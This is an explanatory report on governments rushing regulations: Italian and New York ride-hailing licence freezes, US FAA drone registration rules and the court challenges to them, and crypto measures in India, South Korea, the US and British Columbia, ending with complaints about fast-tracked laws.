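On 2 July 2024, the day before the hearing, the ministry finally issued decree 203, which set up the register, with full operation due 180 days after publication. The government's lawyers filed the decree with the Court the same day.

The Court held that the decree made no difference, because the law still let the ministry issue a decree, suspend it and start again, as it had in 2020. The Court had reasoned in March that the ministry's delay was not what made the law unconstitutional, so ending the delay could not fix it. In *Sentenza n. 137 del 2024*, a commentary on the case, Giubilei (2024) also traces the problem to the lack of any certain end date.

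Striking down the ministry's decisions one at a time might not have been enough. In March 2024 a court in Rome annulled the decree that had suspended the register in 2020, but ANITRAV told the Constitutional Court that this did not restore the original register decree and that municipalities therefore still could not issue licences.

When the Court strikes down a law, the law loses its force the day after the ruling appears in the official gazette, as Servizio Studi del Senato e della Camera's *Il controllo di costituzionalità delle leggi* (2024) explains. That happened on 24 July, while the ministry's decree would have kept the ban until the end of December. However, the ruling did not oblige any municipality to issue licences. The judgment contains no estimate of how many licences the freeze had prevented. It may have prevented few in cities like Rome, which had issued none for 25 years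 before it, and probably prevented more in the smaller towns that had been licensing cars for the cities.

After the ruling, in October 2024, the government issued the long-delayed trip-sheet decree, which required a 20-minute gap between booking and ride whenever a car did not start from its garage or an approved parking area. In 2025 the Constitutional Court annulled this requirement, partly because it could bring back by ministerial decree the kind of duty the Court had struck down in 2020. Calabria won only part of its own case. The Court agreed that the region could help expand the service, but held that it could not give licences to one company without a competition. In January 2026 a committee of the lower house was considering two bills to move hire-car licensing from municipalities to regions.

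### New York's one-year pause

New York's council set an end date for its freeze on new ride-hailing licences. The number of app-based cars had more than quadrupled in three years, to 63,000 (Tannenhauser 2018, *Why Local Council Members Voted to Freeze the Number*). A council committee had been working on a package of bills for months when the Speaker backed it in late July 2018. The full council voted about a week and a half later (Government Technology, *New York City Caps Ride-Sharing Licenses, Requires Data Submission*), passing the cap by 39 to 6 (De La Hoz 2018, *City Council Passes Cap on For-Hire Vehicles*). The cap was an ordinary law, though its final stages were quick, and the mayor signed it on 14 August.

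New York City Council's *Local Law 147 of 2018* (2018) took effect at once. It stopped the Taxi and Limousine Commission, which licenses taxis and hire cars, from issuing new for-hire vehicle licences for 12 months. The law exempted wheelchair-accessible cars and some drivers who were already buying a car through a long lease. The commission could also issue licences for areas that needed more service, if this would not add much to congestion. Existing licences stayed renewable, and the commission told the trade in *No new FHV vehicle licenses for one year* (2018) that applications filed before the law took effect would go ahead.

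During the year, the commission and the city's transport department had to study congestion, drivers' incomes, traffic safety and service in different parts of the city. The law then required the commission to review the number of licences at least once a year, and allowed it to limit them. The council had therefore passed a one-year pause together with a permanent power to continue it.

The ban on new licences would have ended in August 2019 if the commission had done nothing, so the side that wanted the limit had to act. The commission finished its study and adopted new rules that month. The Italian ministry, by contrast, could keep its ban by leaving its work unfinished. New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (2024) describes the early changes to the rules. The sources for the later changes are THE CITY's *Bumpy Road Ahead for Livery Cabs* (2022), Streetsblog NYC's *Judge Blocks City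 From Its Plan to Issue Unlimited EV Uber/Lyft Licenses* (2023) and the commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026).

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | The council pauses new licences for a year, except for accessible cars and a few other cases |
| August 2019 | The commission continues the pause by rule and exempts electric cars |
| June 2021 | The commission removes the exemption for electric cars |
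| March 2022 | The commission refuses new licences for six months, three months after the outgoing mayor backed issuing some |
| November 2023 | A judge blocks new applications under a plan for unlimited electric-car licences, after taxi drivers sue |
| February 2026 | The commission issues new licences only for accessible cars |

The pause has therefore lasted more than seven years in one form or another, longer than Italy's. But New York's commission had to keep justifying it. Its 2019 rules required a review every six months, later every year, covering congestion, drivers' pay and service outside Manhattan. The commission is still judging its own policy, and the rules also let it consider anything else it thinks relevant, but the reviews are public, so a driver who disagrees can read its reasons and figures. For years, the Italian ministry could justify its pause just by pointing to a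 register that did not work.

The exceptions also made New York's limit easier to adjust. Many applications arrived before the judge stopped the electric-car plan. The city issued about 8,100 licences from 9,700 applications, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Implementation and impact of the Green Rides EV for-hire vehicle license program* (2024). About 93 per cent went to individual drivers. The commissioner told the council that the extra cars had not significantly reduced the share of time drivers spent with passengers.

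The cap covered all for-hire vehicles, so it also hit livery businesses, which had little to do with the apps. People traditionally book livery cabs by phone from a local base. In 2022 leaders of that shrinking trade feared that the commission's refusal could be a "death sentence". The city later let some livery owners regain licences that had expired during the pandemic, but only 45 owners did so in the year to January 2026.

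### The case for limiting licences

The best argument for New York's cap was traffic. For-hire vehicles, including taxis, made up 50 to 75 per cent of traffic on some of Manhattan's busiest streets, according to a panel cited in Gothamist's *New York City Council Passes Year-Long Cap On Uber*. Urbanism Next's *NYC extends cap on Uber, for-hire vehicles and adds a ‘cruising cap’* gives the commission's estimate that for-hire cars spent 41 per cent of their time on the road idling. Each new car delays everyone else, and its driver has no reason to take that into account.

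A cap on licences is a blunt way to deal with this, because it limits cars in Staten Island as much as in Midtown and does nothing about private cars. Transport campaigners told the council in 2018 that the cap was no substitute for charging drivers to enter the busiest streets. The city began charging them in January 2025. By October, 11 per cent fewer vehicles were entering the charging zone, and traffic inside it was moving slightly faster. Congestion is now a weaker reason to keep the cap than it was in 2018, although the commission still cites it.

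The mayor presented the 2018 laws as fairness for drivers, whose incomes depend on how many cars share the passengers. The cap may have helped, since the number of licensed for-hire vehicles fell by 14 per cent from August 2019 to February 2026, and trips grew by 4.6 per cent in the last year of that period. But typical weekly earnings on the big apps, before expenses, were $1,100 to $1,400 in the year to January 2026, roughly unchanged since 2021. In 2025 an independent study found that drivers' costs had risen faster than inflation.

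The cap's effects are hard to separate from those of New York's minimum pay rules, which began in 2019. App companies responded to the pay rules by locking drivers out of the apps at times, and some drivers reported losing nearly half their income. Meanwhile, the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (2025) notes that the number of people holding its driver's licence kept growing. Drivers who cannot get a licence for their own car must find a car that is already licensed, so a cap meant to help drivers gives the most help to those who got in early.

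In Italy, the main interest at stake was the money taxi owners had paid for their licences. They can transfer a licence to another driver, and Federnoleggio Confesercenti (2023), which represents the taxi drivers' rivals, put the price at more than €100,000. The rivals think that protecting those sums has kept hire cars out. Still, someone who paid that much under rules that limited competition has a fair complaint if the state suddenly lets in unlimited competitors. In *Disposizioni urgenti in materia di autoservizi pubblici non di linea* (2019), Confartigianato, a federation of small firms, asked Parliament to protect the earnings of both the taxi and hire-car trades.

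AGCM accepted that complaint and proposed that the state buy back licences from taxi drivers who wanted to leave, or compensate them for the fall in value. Entry fees for new hire-car licences, contributions from the apps and extra tax revenue could fund the scheme. Taxi drivers who stayed would get more freedom over their hours, shifts and vehicles. This would have cost money and taken longer to design than a freeze, but it would have let Parliament debate how much the owners deserved and who should pay. The freeze protected the owners' investment without that debate, at the expense of passengers, who faced a shortage of cars.

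## What happened when governments rushed rules for drones?

Police need a way to find the owner of a small drone that strays near an airport or crashes into a crowd. In October 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, announced that hobbyists would have to register their drones. The register opened on December 21 under an interim final rule, which allowed the FAA to take public comments afterward. A court struck the rule down for hobbyists in 2017, and Congress restored it seven months later. Nearly ten years after the rule took effect, the FAA had not replaced it with a final one.

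### The registration rule of December 2015

Federal law has long required owners to register an aircraft before flying it, but the FAA had never applied this rule to model aircraft. On 19 October 2015 the agency announced that it would start doing so, and asked the public how a register should work. It also took advice from a task force whose members, according to the law firm Morrison & Foerster (2015), included Google X and the drone maker DJI.

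The FAA's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) came out on 14 December, took effect on 21 December and was open for comment until 15 January. It covered drones weighing more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and less than 55 pounds. Hobbyists had to give their name, address and email, pay $5 every three years to cover all their drones, and mark each drone with their registration number. An owner who did not register risked a civil penalty of up to $27,500 or, in a criminal case, a fine of up to $250,000 and three years in prison.

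The FAA took some of the task force's advice. It let owners put the registration number inside the battery compartment if they could open it without tools, which suited film-makers and people who build replicas of real aircraft. However, the task force had wanted the FAA to collect only names and street addresses and to keep them private. The FAA also required email addresses, and it let anyone with a drone's registration number look up the owner's name and address. The task force had also asked for milder penalties, because the existing ones dated from efforts to deter drug traffickers and tax evaders. The FAA kept them and said it would also use education to get owners to comply.

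A comment period on a draft would have let hobbyists object to these choices. In its October request, the FAA asked general questions, including who should see the data, but hobbyists learned what it had decided only a week before the rule took effect.

### Did the FAA have good cause?

The FAA's main argument for skipping notice and comment was that hobby drone sales would rise sharply before Christmas. About 200,000 hobby drones were in use in 2014, and the agency expected people to buy 1.6 million in 2015, half of them in the last three months. It argued that many new owners would know nothing about airspace. Registration would make them read a safety summary before their first flight and help investigators identify the owner if something went wrong.

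The FAA listed recent incidents to show the danger. In June 2015 a drone over a California wildfire grounded firefighting aircraft for two and a half hours. In September a falling drone injured an 11-month-old girl in Pasadena. The agency concluded that waiting for comments would be contrary to the public interest.

The FAA also argued that waiting was impracticable because its paper registration system could not handle so many drones. Using that system for all small drones would cost more than $775 million over five years, compared with $56 million for the online system. The FAA also pointed out that it had already considered public comments on the October request and on a broader February proposal for small drones.

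Critics replied that the FAA had created the rush itself. Congress had told it in February 2012 to write rules for bringing drones safely into the airspace by 30 September 2015, and it had missed that deadline. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argued that an agency cannot cite deadline pressure caused by its own inaction, and noted that an appeals court had told the FAA so in 1990. The FAA could also have foreseen the Christmas sales season. If it had proposed registering hobbyists in February 2015, along with its broader proposal, it would have had ten months to take comments.

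Morrison & Foerster called the argument about the paper system circular, since hobbyists had no paperwork to avoid until the FAA required them to register. The FAA's own cost estimate supports this criticism. The agency assumed that hobbyists would otherwise not register at all, so all the predicted savings came from commercial users. Yet the FAA did not plan to open the online system to them until 31 March 2016, which left time to take comments first.

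The safety figures are harder to judge. The FAA wrote that reports of unsafe flights had "escalated at an increasing rate" over several months. Taylor (2015), in *Petition for Review*, the lawsuit that later brought down the rule, attached the agency's monthly counts:

| Month | Reports in 2014 | Reports in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| August | 30 | 193 |
| September | 41 | 127 |
| October | 41 | 137 |
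| November | 33 | 96 |

Drone reports were falling when the FAA wrote this, probably because fewer people fly drones in colder weather, but there were still at least about three times as many as a year earlier. The increase was a good reason to make a rule, but a weaker reason to make it in two months.

The reported incidents also varied widely in seriousness. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, the hobbyists' national association, studied 764 of the reports and classed only 27 as near mid-air collisions. According to people who cited the study to the FAA, most of the others were simply sightings.

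One member of the public suggested a smaller emergency rule requiring shops to give buyers the safety rules at the point of sale. This would have reached Christmas buyers just as quickly, and the FAA could then have taken public comments about the register in the ordinary way. It would not have helped investigators trace an owner, but critics doubted that the register would either, because they expected reckless flyers not to sign up. Some recalled that the government had once licensed Citizens' Band radio users and had given up.

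The FAA sensibly limited the haste by giving people who had already flown their drones until 19 February to register, so the immediate duty fell on the new owners it was worried about. The agency also had some supporters, including Modovolate Aviation, a drone company that wanted an emergency rule because it feared the ordinary procedure would take two years.

### Taylor v. Huerta

John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist from Maryland, filed his petition on Christmas Eve 2015 without a lawyer. He relied on section 336 of a 2012 Act, in which Congress said the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The Act defined a model aircraft as an unmanned aircraft that someone flies for recreation and keeps within sight, and most hobby drones fit that definition.

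TechFreedom, a technology policy group, also sued. It argued that Congress had not given the FAA this power, that the agency had broken the law by skipping public comment, and that the holiday rush did not justify doing so.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Taylor on 19 May 2017. The FAA had argued that it was not making a new rule, since the law already required owners to register aircraft and it had chosen not to enforce this against hobbyists. Writing for three judges in *Taylor v. Huerta*, Kavanaugh (2017) rejected this argument because the rule imposed fees, paperwork and penalties on people who had never had to deal with the FAA. The agency also pointed out that the 2012 Act was meant to improve aviation safety. The court accepted that registration might make flying safer, but held that this general aim could not override a clear ban.

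The judges decided the case on the 2012 Act alone and did not consider whether the FAA had good cause to skip comments. If the agency had lost over the skipped comments, it could have taken comments and issued the rule again, but because it lost under the Act, only Congress could bring registration back.

Haste did not cause this defeat. Many replies to the October request had cited section 336, and the Mercatus Center had warned that a court might overturn the rule. The FAA answered that section 336 barred only rules that applied solely to model aircraft, so more comments would probably not have changed its mind. The agency could have avoided the problem by asking Congress to amend the Act first, but Congress probably would not have done so by Christmas.

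Spivak and Deeks (2017), in *DC Circuit Shoots Down Drone Regulations*, thought the judges were probably right but that the case was closer than the opinion suggested. Section 336 also preserved the FAA's power to act against hobbyists who endangered the airspace, so the agency may honestly have believed it was only enforcing an old duty more fully. The article also reported that 764,830 hobbyists had registered by then. They had spent up to 17 months complying with a rule the FAA had no power to impose on them. The agency offered to refund their $5 and delete their records, according to the trade publication Unmanned Aerial.

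Taylor lost a second challenge, to an FAA notice that banned model aircraft from a zone around Washington. He filed more than two months after the 60-day deadline for challenging such an order. He had not heard of the notice until the FAA publicised it, but the court held that publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, was sufficient. Hobbyists who don't read the Federal Register can lose the right to sue before they know a rule exists.

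### How Congress restored the rule

Congress overrode the court's decision in the annual defence Act, which President Trump signed on 12 December 2017. *New Drone Provisions Enacted Through National Defense Legislation* (Roberson, 2017) explained that section 1092 restored the registration requirement for all drones. Its single sentence put the rules that the court had struck down back into effect that same day. *Just in Time for the Holidays Drone Registration is Back* (Wiley, 2017), a law firm article, noted that the provision was part of a 740-page Act. Hobbyists again had to register just before Christmas, this time with no grace period in the text.

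The new law gave the register the approval of elected legislators, which it had lacked. But the law was part of the defence budget, which a member could hardly have voted against over drone registration alone. Congress also restored the FAA's 2015 rules unchanged, without addressing the complaints about penalties and privacy or setting a deadline for a final rule.

By the end of May 2018, 936,957 hobbyists had registered, which suggests that the register was easy to use and that many owners were willing to comply. The total doesn't show whether registration made flying safer, since critics complained mainly about the people who would not register.

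### The 2019 rule on outside markings

The option of putting the registration number in the battery compartment later became a security concern. If a drone landed somewhere it should not have been, a police officer might have to open it to find the number, which could set off a bomb hidden inside. The FAA's *External Marking Requirement for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2019), another interim final rule, required owners to put the number on the outside. The agency published the rule on 13 February 2019, and owners had to comply from 25 February, before comments closed on 15 March.

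This time the FAA had a better reason for skipping public comment. A public proposal would have drawn attention to the weakness months before a rule could fix it, which might have put people in danger. The agency could not have avoided that problem by starting earlier.

The FAA's own delay weakened this argument. Police and security officials had raised the danger at a meeting in December 2016, and the Federal Protective Service, which guards government buildings, asked for the change in May 2017. The FAA said it had waited because of Taylor's lawsuit, since hobbyists owned most of the registered drones. The lawsuit explains the delay until December 2017, when Congress settled the question, but not the next 14 months. Even during the lawsuit, the FAA could have changed the rule for commercial drones, which the court's ruling did not affect.

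The FAA's plan to stop owners hiding the numbers was also public nine months in advance. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2018) reported in May 2018 that the government's published list of planned rules included one on outside markings. The article described the aim as identifying and tracking drones and did not mention bombs, so it may not have given an attacker any ideas.

Even if the case for haste was weaker than it looked, the rule placed little burden on owners, who had to move a label or write the number again. Film-makers and replica builders lost the option the FAA had given them in 2015, and the agency explained that the safety of first responders mattered more than how a drone looked.

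When the FAA issued its drone ID marking rule, it said it would consider public comments, according to the Department of the Interior's *FAA Makes Major Drone ID Marking Change*. The requirement is still in force and the FAA has not amended it, according to the regulatory text CustomsMobile checked in February 2026. Keeping the rule makes sense because hidden bombs are still a danger.

### Still an interim rule in 2025

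The registration rule has also lasted, though there is less reason for it to remain interim. In its *Department Regulatory and Deregulatory Agenda* (2023), the Department of Transportation, which oversees the FAA, forecast a final rule for February 2024. By the *Department Regulatory and Deregulatory Agenda* (2025), published that September, almost ten years after the comment period closed, the department had moved the rule to a list of long-term actions.

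Other rules have changed some of the law around the register. In December 2020, for example, the FAA published a final rule removing the special rule for model aircraft, according to its list of *Recently Published* rules. Registration has become routine. The FAA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) counted 235,166 registrations in 2024, each taking about five minutes, and nearly as many people removing themselves from the register. When the FAA asked the public about this paperwork, it received three comments. Two recommended changes that would have required amending its drone rules, and the FAA set them aside because the consultation covered only the paperwork.

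The ordinary procedure has been much slower for another drone rule. In 2016 Congress told the FAA to let operators of sites such as oil and chemical plants apply for limits on drones flying nearby. The FAA sent a proposed rule to the White House for review in May 2025, and the review office cleared it on 24 April 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves FAA UAS ‘No Fly’ Designation NPRM* (2026). The FAA was then ready to ask the public for comments, nearly ten years after Congress acted. In 2015 it had opened the hobbyists' register about two months after announcing it.

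## What happened when governments rushed rules for cryptocurrency?

A cryptocurrency such as bitcoin is a digital token that people can hold and send to each other without a bank. Most newcomers buy theirs on an exchange, a company that swaps tokens for ordinary money and needs banks because its customers pay by bank transfer. Bitcoin also depends on miners, firms that run powerful computers around the clock to process transactions and earn new coins in return.

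Governments have hurried to regulate cryptocurrency for two reasons. South Korea in 2017 and India in 2018 acted through the banks because they worried that buyers could lose their savings and criminals could hide their profits. The Canadian province of British Columbia in 2022 and the United States in 2024 worried about the electricity that miners use.

### India's circular

On 5 April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, announced that banks must stop serving crypto businesses. The RBI issued the order the next day in a four-paragraph circular, *Prohibition on dealing in Virtual Currencies (VCs)* (2018), which took effect immediately and had no end date. Banks could no longer open accounts for exchanges, lend against tokens or handle payments for buying and selling them. They had three months to drop the crypto customers they already had.

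The Reserve Bank of India had no mandate to regulate crypto directly. But it supervises the banks, so it could use its powers under three existing Acts without a vote in Parliament.

The RBI issued the order suddenly, although it had warned the public about crypto three times since December 2013, according to *Internet and Mobile Association of India v. Reserve Bank of India* (2020), the Supreme Court of India judgment that ended the circular. In November 2017, a committee of senior officials from several ministries and regulators thought a ban would be hard to enforce and could drive some operators underground. In February 2018 the RBI's deputy governor argued for a ban, and the rest of the committee came to agree. In March the tax authority drafted a scheme that would have changed the law first and, because many people had already invested, proceeded in steps. On 2 April the RBI itself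 sent the government a note suggesting that any ban or regulation needed suitable legal provisions, but it issued the circular four days later without them.

The RBI cited money laundering and risks to consumers and market integrity. Bitcoin's total value had fallen by nearly $200 billion within about two months of its December 2017 peak, so many buyers had lost money well before the circular came out. In its 2017–18 annual report, the RBI acknowledged that crypto might not yet endanger the financial system as a whole.

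The circular hit the exchanges hardest. Three of them together had about 1.7 million verified users and held 13.65 billion rupees of those users' money. Traders could still buy from one another, and some exchanges began matching buyers and sellers, who then paid each other directly. In its annual report, the RBI had warned that trade might move from exchanges to direct deals, which might involve more cash.

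Some banks went further than the RBI had ordered. In May 2018 Discidium, a crypto company, asked its bank to close the account and pay out the balance of about 120 million rupees. The bank replied that it had referred the request to higher authorities. The RBI later told the Supreme Court that it had never ordered a freeze. But the company still did not have its money in March 2020, when the judges ordered the RBI to have the money released with interest.

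### Why the Supreme Court struck it down

Several exchanges and an internet industry association challenged the circular. The Supreme Court barred the lower courts from hearing such cases in May 2018, and in October it adjourned its own hearing so that the government's committee could finish its work. The circular stayed in force in the meantime.

The firms had sent the RBI their objections in late May 2018. The RBI replied in July, but the Court found the reply inadequate and in August 2019 ordered a point-by-point answer, which the firms received in September, 17 months after the circular. Consulting on a draft would have allowed the same exchange before the firms lost their bank accounts.

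One firm had proposed safeguards such as electronic identity checks, minimum capital for exchanges, insurance for tokens and a shared dashboard for the authorities. The RBI thought these would not work well enough and said several were outside its control. For example, it does not regulate insurers, and a dashboard would have needed rules from other agencies. A regulator acting alone and quickly can use only its own powers, and the RBI's main power was its control over the banks.

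The Court decided the case on 4 March 2020. The circular had almost wiped out the exchanges, so it limited the constitutional right to carry on a business, and the RBI had to show that it was proportionate. The Court used a test with four parts:

1. The measure has a proper purpose.
2. It has a rational connection to that purpose.
3. No less invasive alternative would do.
4. The importance of the aim justifies the limit on the right.

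The judges accepted much of the RBI's case, including that it may act before harm occurs, and they declined to examine closely its late answers about the alternatives. But the Court wanted "at least some semblance of any damage" and found none. The RBI had been watching crypto for five years or more, yet it had not shown that any bank had ever suffered a loss, directly or indirectly, from serving an exchange.

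The RBI's position also counted against it, because it insisted that it had not banned crypto, yet the circular had cut a legal trade off from the banks. The government, meanwhile, had produced two contradictory draft bills, one that would have allowed trading on recognised exchanges and another that would have banned private cryptocurrencies altogether.

The banks had been serving exchanges for years, long enough for a real danger to leave some trace in their accounts. This weakens the obvious objection to the Court's reasoning, that a bank supervisor cannot prevent a loss if it must first find one. The Court also held that the RBI's proper concern is the institutions it regulates, so harm to buyers did not help the RBI's case. The RBI's example of such harm was GainBitcoin, a fraud it put at 20 billion rupees, but the victims were investors and not banks.

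The judges compared the RBI's circular with the British Treasury's order in *Bank Mellat*, which required financial firms to stop dealing with an Iranian bank. Under the British statute, a general order of this kind lapses unless both Houses of Parliament approve it within 28 days. The circular needed no such approval and could have lasted indefinitely.

Even after the judgment, some banks kept citing the circular to warn customers off crypto. In May 2021 the Reserve Bank of India had to tell them to stop, in *Customer Due Diligence for transactions in Virtual Currencies (VC)* (2021).

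India still has no general law on crypto. The government taxes profits at 30 per cent, and its only other rules cover money laundering and reporting (ANI, *Parliament Panel*, 2026). In July 2026 the Reserve Bank of India told a parliamentary committee that India should not legalise crypto at this stage (Business Today, *Virtual digital assets like cryptocurrency a threat to economy*, 2026). In September the finance ministry opposed regulating it (Hindustan Times, *Centre opposes cryptocurrency regulation over investor risks*, 2026). The committee was still preparing its report in October (Business Standard, *Parliamentary panel may recommend govt for action on monitoring crypto*, 2026).

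### South Korea's guidance to banks

In December 2017, the month the market peaked, South Korean vice-ministers from several departments agreed on emergency measures against speculation and crypto-related crime. Baek's *Constitutional Court Dismisses Constitutional Complaint on 'Cryptocurrency Regulation Measures'* lists the main ones. Minors could not open accounts. Financial institutions could not hold cryptocurrencies, invest in them or take them as collateral. Customers could move money into or out of an exchange only through an account in their own verified name at the bank the exchange used.

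The Korean measures were less severe than India's circular, because exchanges kept their banks, and verified adults could still trade. They were the kind of less invasive alternative that the Indian judges later asked about. In 2019 the RBI argued that electronic identity checks might not be enough, because it would first have to understand how the various kinds of token worked, and too much about them was still uncertain.

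The Korean government had told banks what it expected of them without passing a law or issuing a decree. On 30 December 2017 a Seoul law firm, Anguk Law Offices, filed a complaint through the Constitutional Court's website. The firm argued that cryptocurrencies are property and that the government could not restrict the trade through guidance with no legal basis (Nam, 2018, *Constitutional Court to decide on digital token*).

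The Court took almost four years to rule. On 25 November 2021 it dismissed the complaint by five votes to four, without deciding whether the measures were lawful. It can review only exercises of public authority, and the majority held that the measures did not qualify. The majority considered the real-name system a "phased guideline" meant to encourage banks to comply voluntarily. Prices in Korea had repeatedly soared and crashed, and other countries were asking for cooperation against money laundering, so the majority thought banks had good reasons of their own to follow the guidance.

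The four dissenting judges thought the measures were an exercise of public authority and broke the rule that only a statute may restrict basic rights.

The dissent is more convincing on this point. The majority asked whether the banks had a choice, but the complaint came from people who wanted to trade, and they could not opt out of rules their bank had adopted, even if the bank had complied willingly. The majority's approach also encourages a government to use informal measures, because it can then restrict a trade without defending the restriction in the Constitutional Court. In 2022 the Court relied on the same ground when it unanimously rejected a complaint about another 2017 measure, a ban on selling new coins to the public. The company that brought the case had also complained that neither the government nor the National Assembly had followed the ban with legislation, according to Asia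 Economy's *Constitutional Court Unanimously Dismisses 'Ban on Initial Coin Offerings' Policy*.

Legal form mattered in India too. The RBI's announcement of 5 April and its circular of 6 April contained the same prohibition, but the Supreme Court set aside only the circular, because the announcement was not a statutory direction.

South Korea did better than India in one respect, because its parliament eventually legislated. In March 2020 it amended a financial reporting law to require crypto businesses to register with the government's Financial Intelligence Unit. Running a crypto business without registering was punishable by up to five years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won (Supreme Court of Korea, 2025). The amendment gave the regulation of crypto firms a statutory basis a little over two years after the emergency measures and 20 months before the Constitutional Court ruled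 on them.

### The American survey of miners

The US measure was a compulsory survey of cryptocurrency miners. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, wanted to know where miners were and how much electricity they used. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency must normally go through steps similar to notice and comment to get clearance before it collects information from the public. The Act has an emergency route that skips these steps, and the White House budget office approved the survey by that route on 26 January 2024. The survey covered 82 mining companies, according to Rowe (2024).

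The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the EIA in court, said the agency needed the data to prevent power cuts or price spikes in extreme weather the following winter, and that ordinary clearance takes several months. But ordinary clearance begun in January would still have finished well before that winter. The EIA would have had less time to collect and use the answers, so it had reason to start promptly, but this was a weak basis for an emergency.

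Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, sued in federal court in Texas. They disputed that miners put the grid at risk in cold weather, arguing that miners are among the first users to cut their demand. They won a temporary restraining order a day later, on 23 February (Baker McKenzie, *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey*, 2024).

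The EIA had tried to avoid the order by promising not to enforce the survey before 25 March. Judge Alan Albright found this inadequate because the promise did not bind the other agencies involved and the companies could not enforce it. It also did nothing to reduce the work of answering. Comment periods exist partly to catch mistakes like the EIA's estimate that the form would take 30 minutes. The companies said they had already spent more than 40 hours on it, and Albright called the estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading" in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024).

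The head of an agency can use the emergency route only after finding that the normal procedure is reasonably likely to cause public harm. Albright thought the EIA's facts fell "far short" of this standard. His order was provisional, so he decided only that the companies were likely to win.

The budget office withdrew its emergency approval three days after the order, and the two sides settled on 1 March, before a final ruling. According to Blockworks' *EIA to drop emergency bitcoin miner survey following court battle*, the EIA agreed to destroy the answers it had received and to publish a new notice in the Federal Register. It could survey miners again only after taking public comments.

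The Texas Blockchain Council said in a press release that the government had misused its emergency powers "to attack a legitimate industry for political purposes" (Disruption Banking, *The U.S. Department of Energy and Energy Information Administration Agree to Discontinue*, 2024). The order contains no finding of a political motive. The EIA told Fortune (2024) that it hoped to work with miners to give the public a clear picture of their energy use, as it does with other industries.

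The EIA was not restricting anyone's business, and good figures would have helped it judge whether any restriction was necessary. The RBI lost in India because it had no evidence of harm, whereas the EIA was trying to collect some. Because the EIA used the emergency procedure, it lost the answers it had already collected and had to start again.

### British Columbia's pause

British Columbia knew from crypto miners' applications how much electricity they wanted. By December 2022, the applications covered 21 projects and totalled 1,403 megawatts, enough for about 570,000 homes (National Observer, 2022). BC Hydro, the publicly owned power company, had a legal duty to connect the projects.

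On 21 December 2022 a cabinet order suspended that duty for new mining projects for 18 months. Lawson Lundell's *Pausing the Crypto-Mining Energy Drain* explains that the order was a direction to the utilities commission, which regulates BC Hydro. The federal emergency orders that had applied to Canadian crypto platforms earlier that year did not go through the commission.

The Government of British Columbia (2022) said that it wanted to save clean electricity for its climate and economic goals. The energy minister, Josie Osborne, complained that mining used huge amounts of power and created very few local jobs. The province promised to use the 18 months to consult the industry and First Nations and to write permanent rules. Existing miners were exempt, as were projects that were "well advanced" in the connection process, according to Global News. This protected companies that had already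 spent money based on the old rules.

On 28 June 2024, within days of when the 18-month pause was due to end, the cabinet made the Province of British Columbia's *Cryptocurrency Power Regulation* (2024), which prohibits BC Hydro from supplying new crypto projects. The regulation went further than the 2022 order, which had removed the company's duty to connect new miners but not its power to do so. The cabinet made the regulation under a section of the Utilities Commission Act, but the legislature did not vote on it.

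The British Columbia government also changed its public description of the pause. Its consultation web page, *Electrical Connections for Cryptocurrency Mining*, called it an "18-month, temporary suspension". A later version called it only a "temporary suspension", when officials were still developing the permanent policy.

### Fast losses and slow ones

| | India | South Korea | United States | British Columbia |
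|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Central bank's order to banks | Government guidance to banks | Compulsory survey with emergency clearance | Cabinet order to the utilities commission |
| Reason given | Risks to consumers and markets, money laundering | Speculation and crime | Power cuts and price spikes in extreme weather | Demand for scarce clean electricity |
| Scope | All crypto businesses | Minors, unverified accounts and banks' own holdings | 82 mining companies | New mining connections |
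| Outcome | Struck down after 23 months | Court refused to review it | Withdrawn after about five weeks | Followed by a prohibition in 2024 |

Rushing rules is easier to defend when people could lose money. Bitcoin's fall after December 2017 took about two months, and no parliament was likely to finish a law in that time. South Korea's took more than two years, and India's has not passed one. The Korean measures came early enough to keep some buyers out near the peak. The Indian circular came about two months after the sharp fall that the RBI described, so it could not have prevented those losses. The RBI would have lost little by consulting on a draft first.

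Financial restrictions can also do harm as quickly as they prevent it. An exchange without a bank account cannot serve its customers, and a freeze like Discidium's can ruin a healthy firm. The Korean approach carried less of this risk because people could still withdraw their money through a verified account.

Electricity use grows more slowly. A large mine needs a connection before it can draw power, so the utility can count connection requests and estimate their effect in advance. This usually leaves time for the ordinary procedure, and the American government failed to persuade the judge that it had a reason to skip it.

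A slow harm can justify a quick pause if each step towards it is hard to reverse. If British Columbia had consulted first, BC Hydro would have had to keep connecting miners in the meantime, and any permanent rule would then have had to cut off paying customers or leave them connected. Californian cities can freeze building for the same reason while they rewrite a zoning plan. Existing miners in British Columbia lost nothing from the pause, but it was expensive for anyone who had bought land or equipment for a project that was not far enough along to escape it.

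The drawback of a pause against a slow harm is that the pause has no natural end. A market crash passes and a winter ends, but a province replacing fossil fuels with electricity will need more power every year. The Government of British Columbia (2024) gave much the same reasons for regulating miners as it had in 2022: they used a great deal of electricity, created few jobs and competed with homes and new industries for clean power.

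## What does haste cost in legitimacy, and what does delay cost?

Scooters, ride-hailing, drones and cryptocurrency provide only a handful of cases, and people tend to remember the rushed rules that went wrong. Evidence from other kinds of law-making gives a better idea of how often haste does damage and how much the public minds. The main argument for speed is the harm that happens while a government is still consulting.

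### Complaints about fast laws

For its 2009 inquiry, the House of Lords Constitution Committee asked lawyers, campaigners, officials and politicians what goes wrong when Parliament fast-tracks a bill. The table groups their main complaints by the kind of legitimacy affected.

| Legitimacy | Complaint |
|---|---|
| Input | Outside groups cannot read the bill and respond in time |
| Input | The government controls the timetable, and Parliament hardly ever refuses a request for speed |
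| Process | Members have too little time to examine the bill |
| Process | Ministers exaggerate the urgency, or move faster than their reason for haste requires |
| Process | Ministers slip in clauses that are not urgent |
| Output | Drafting errors get through |
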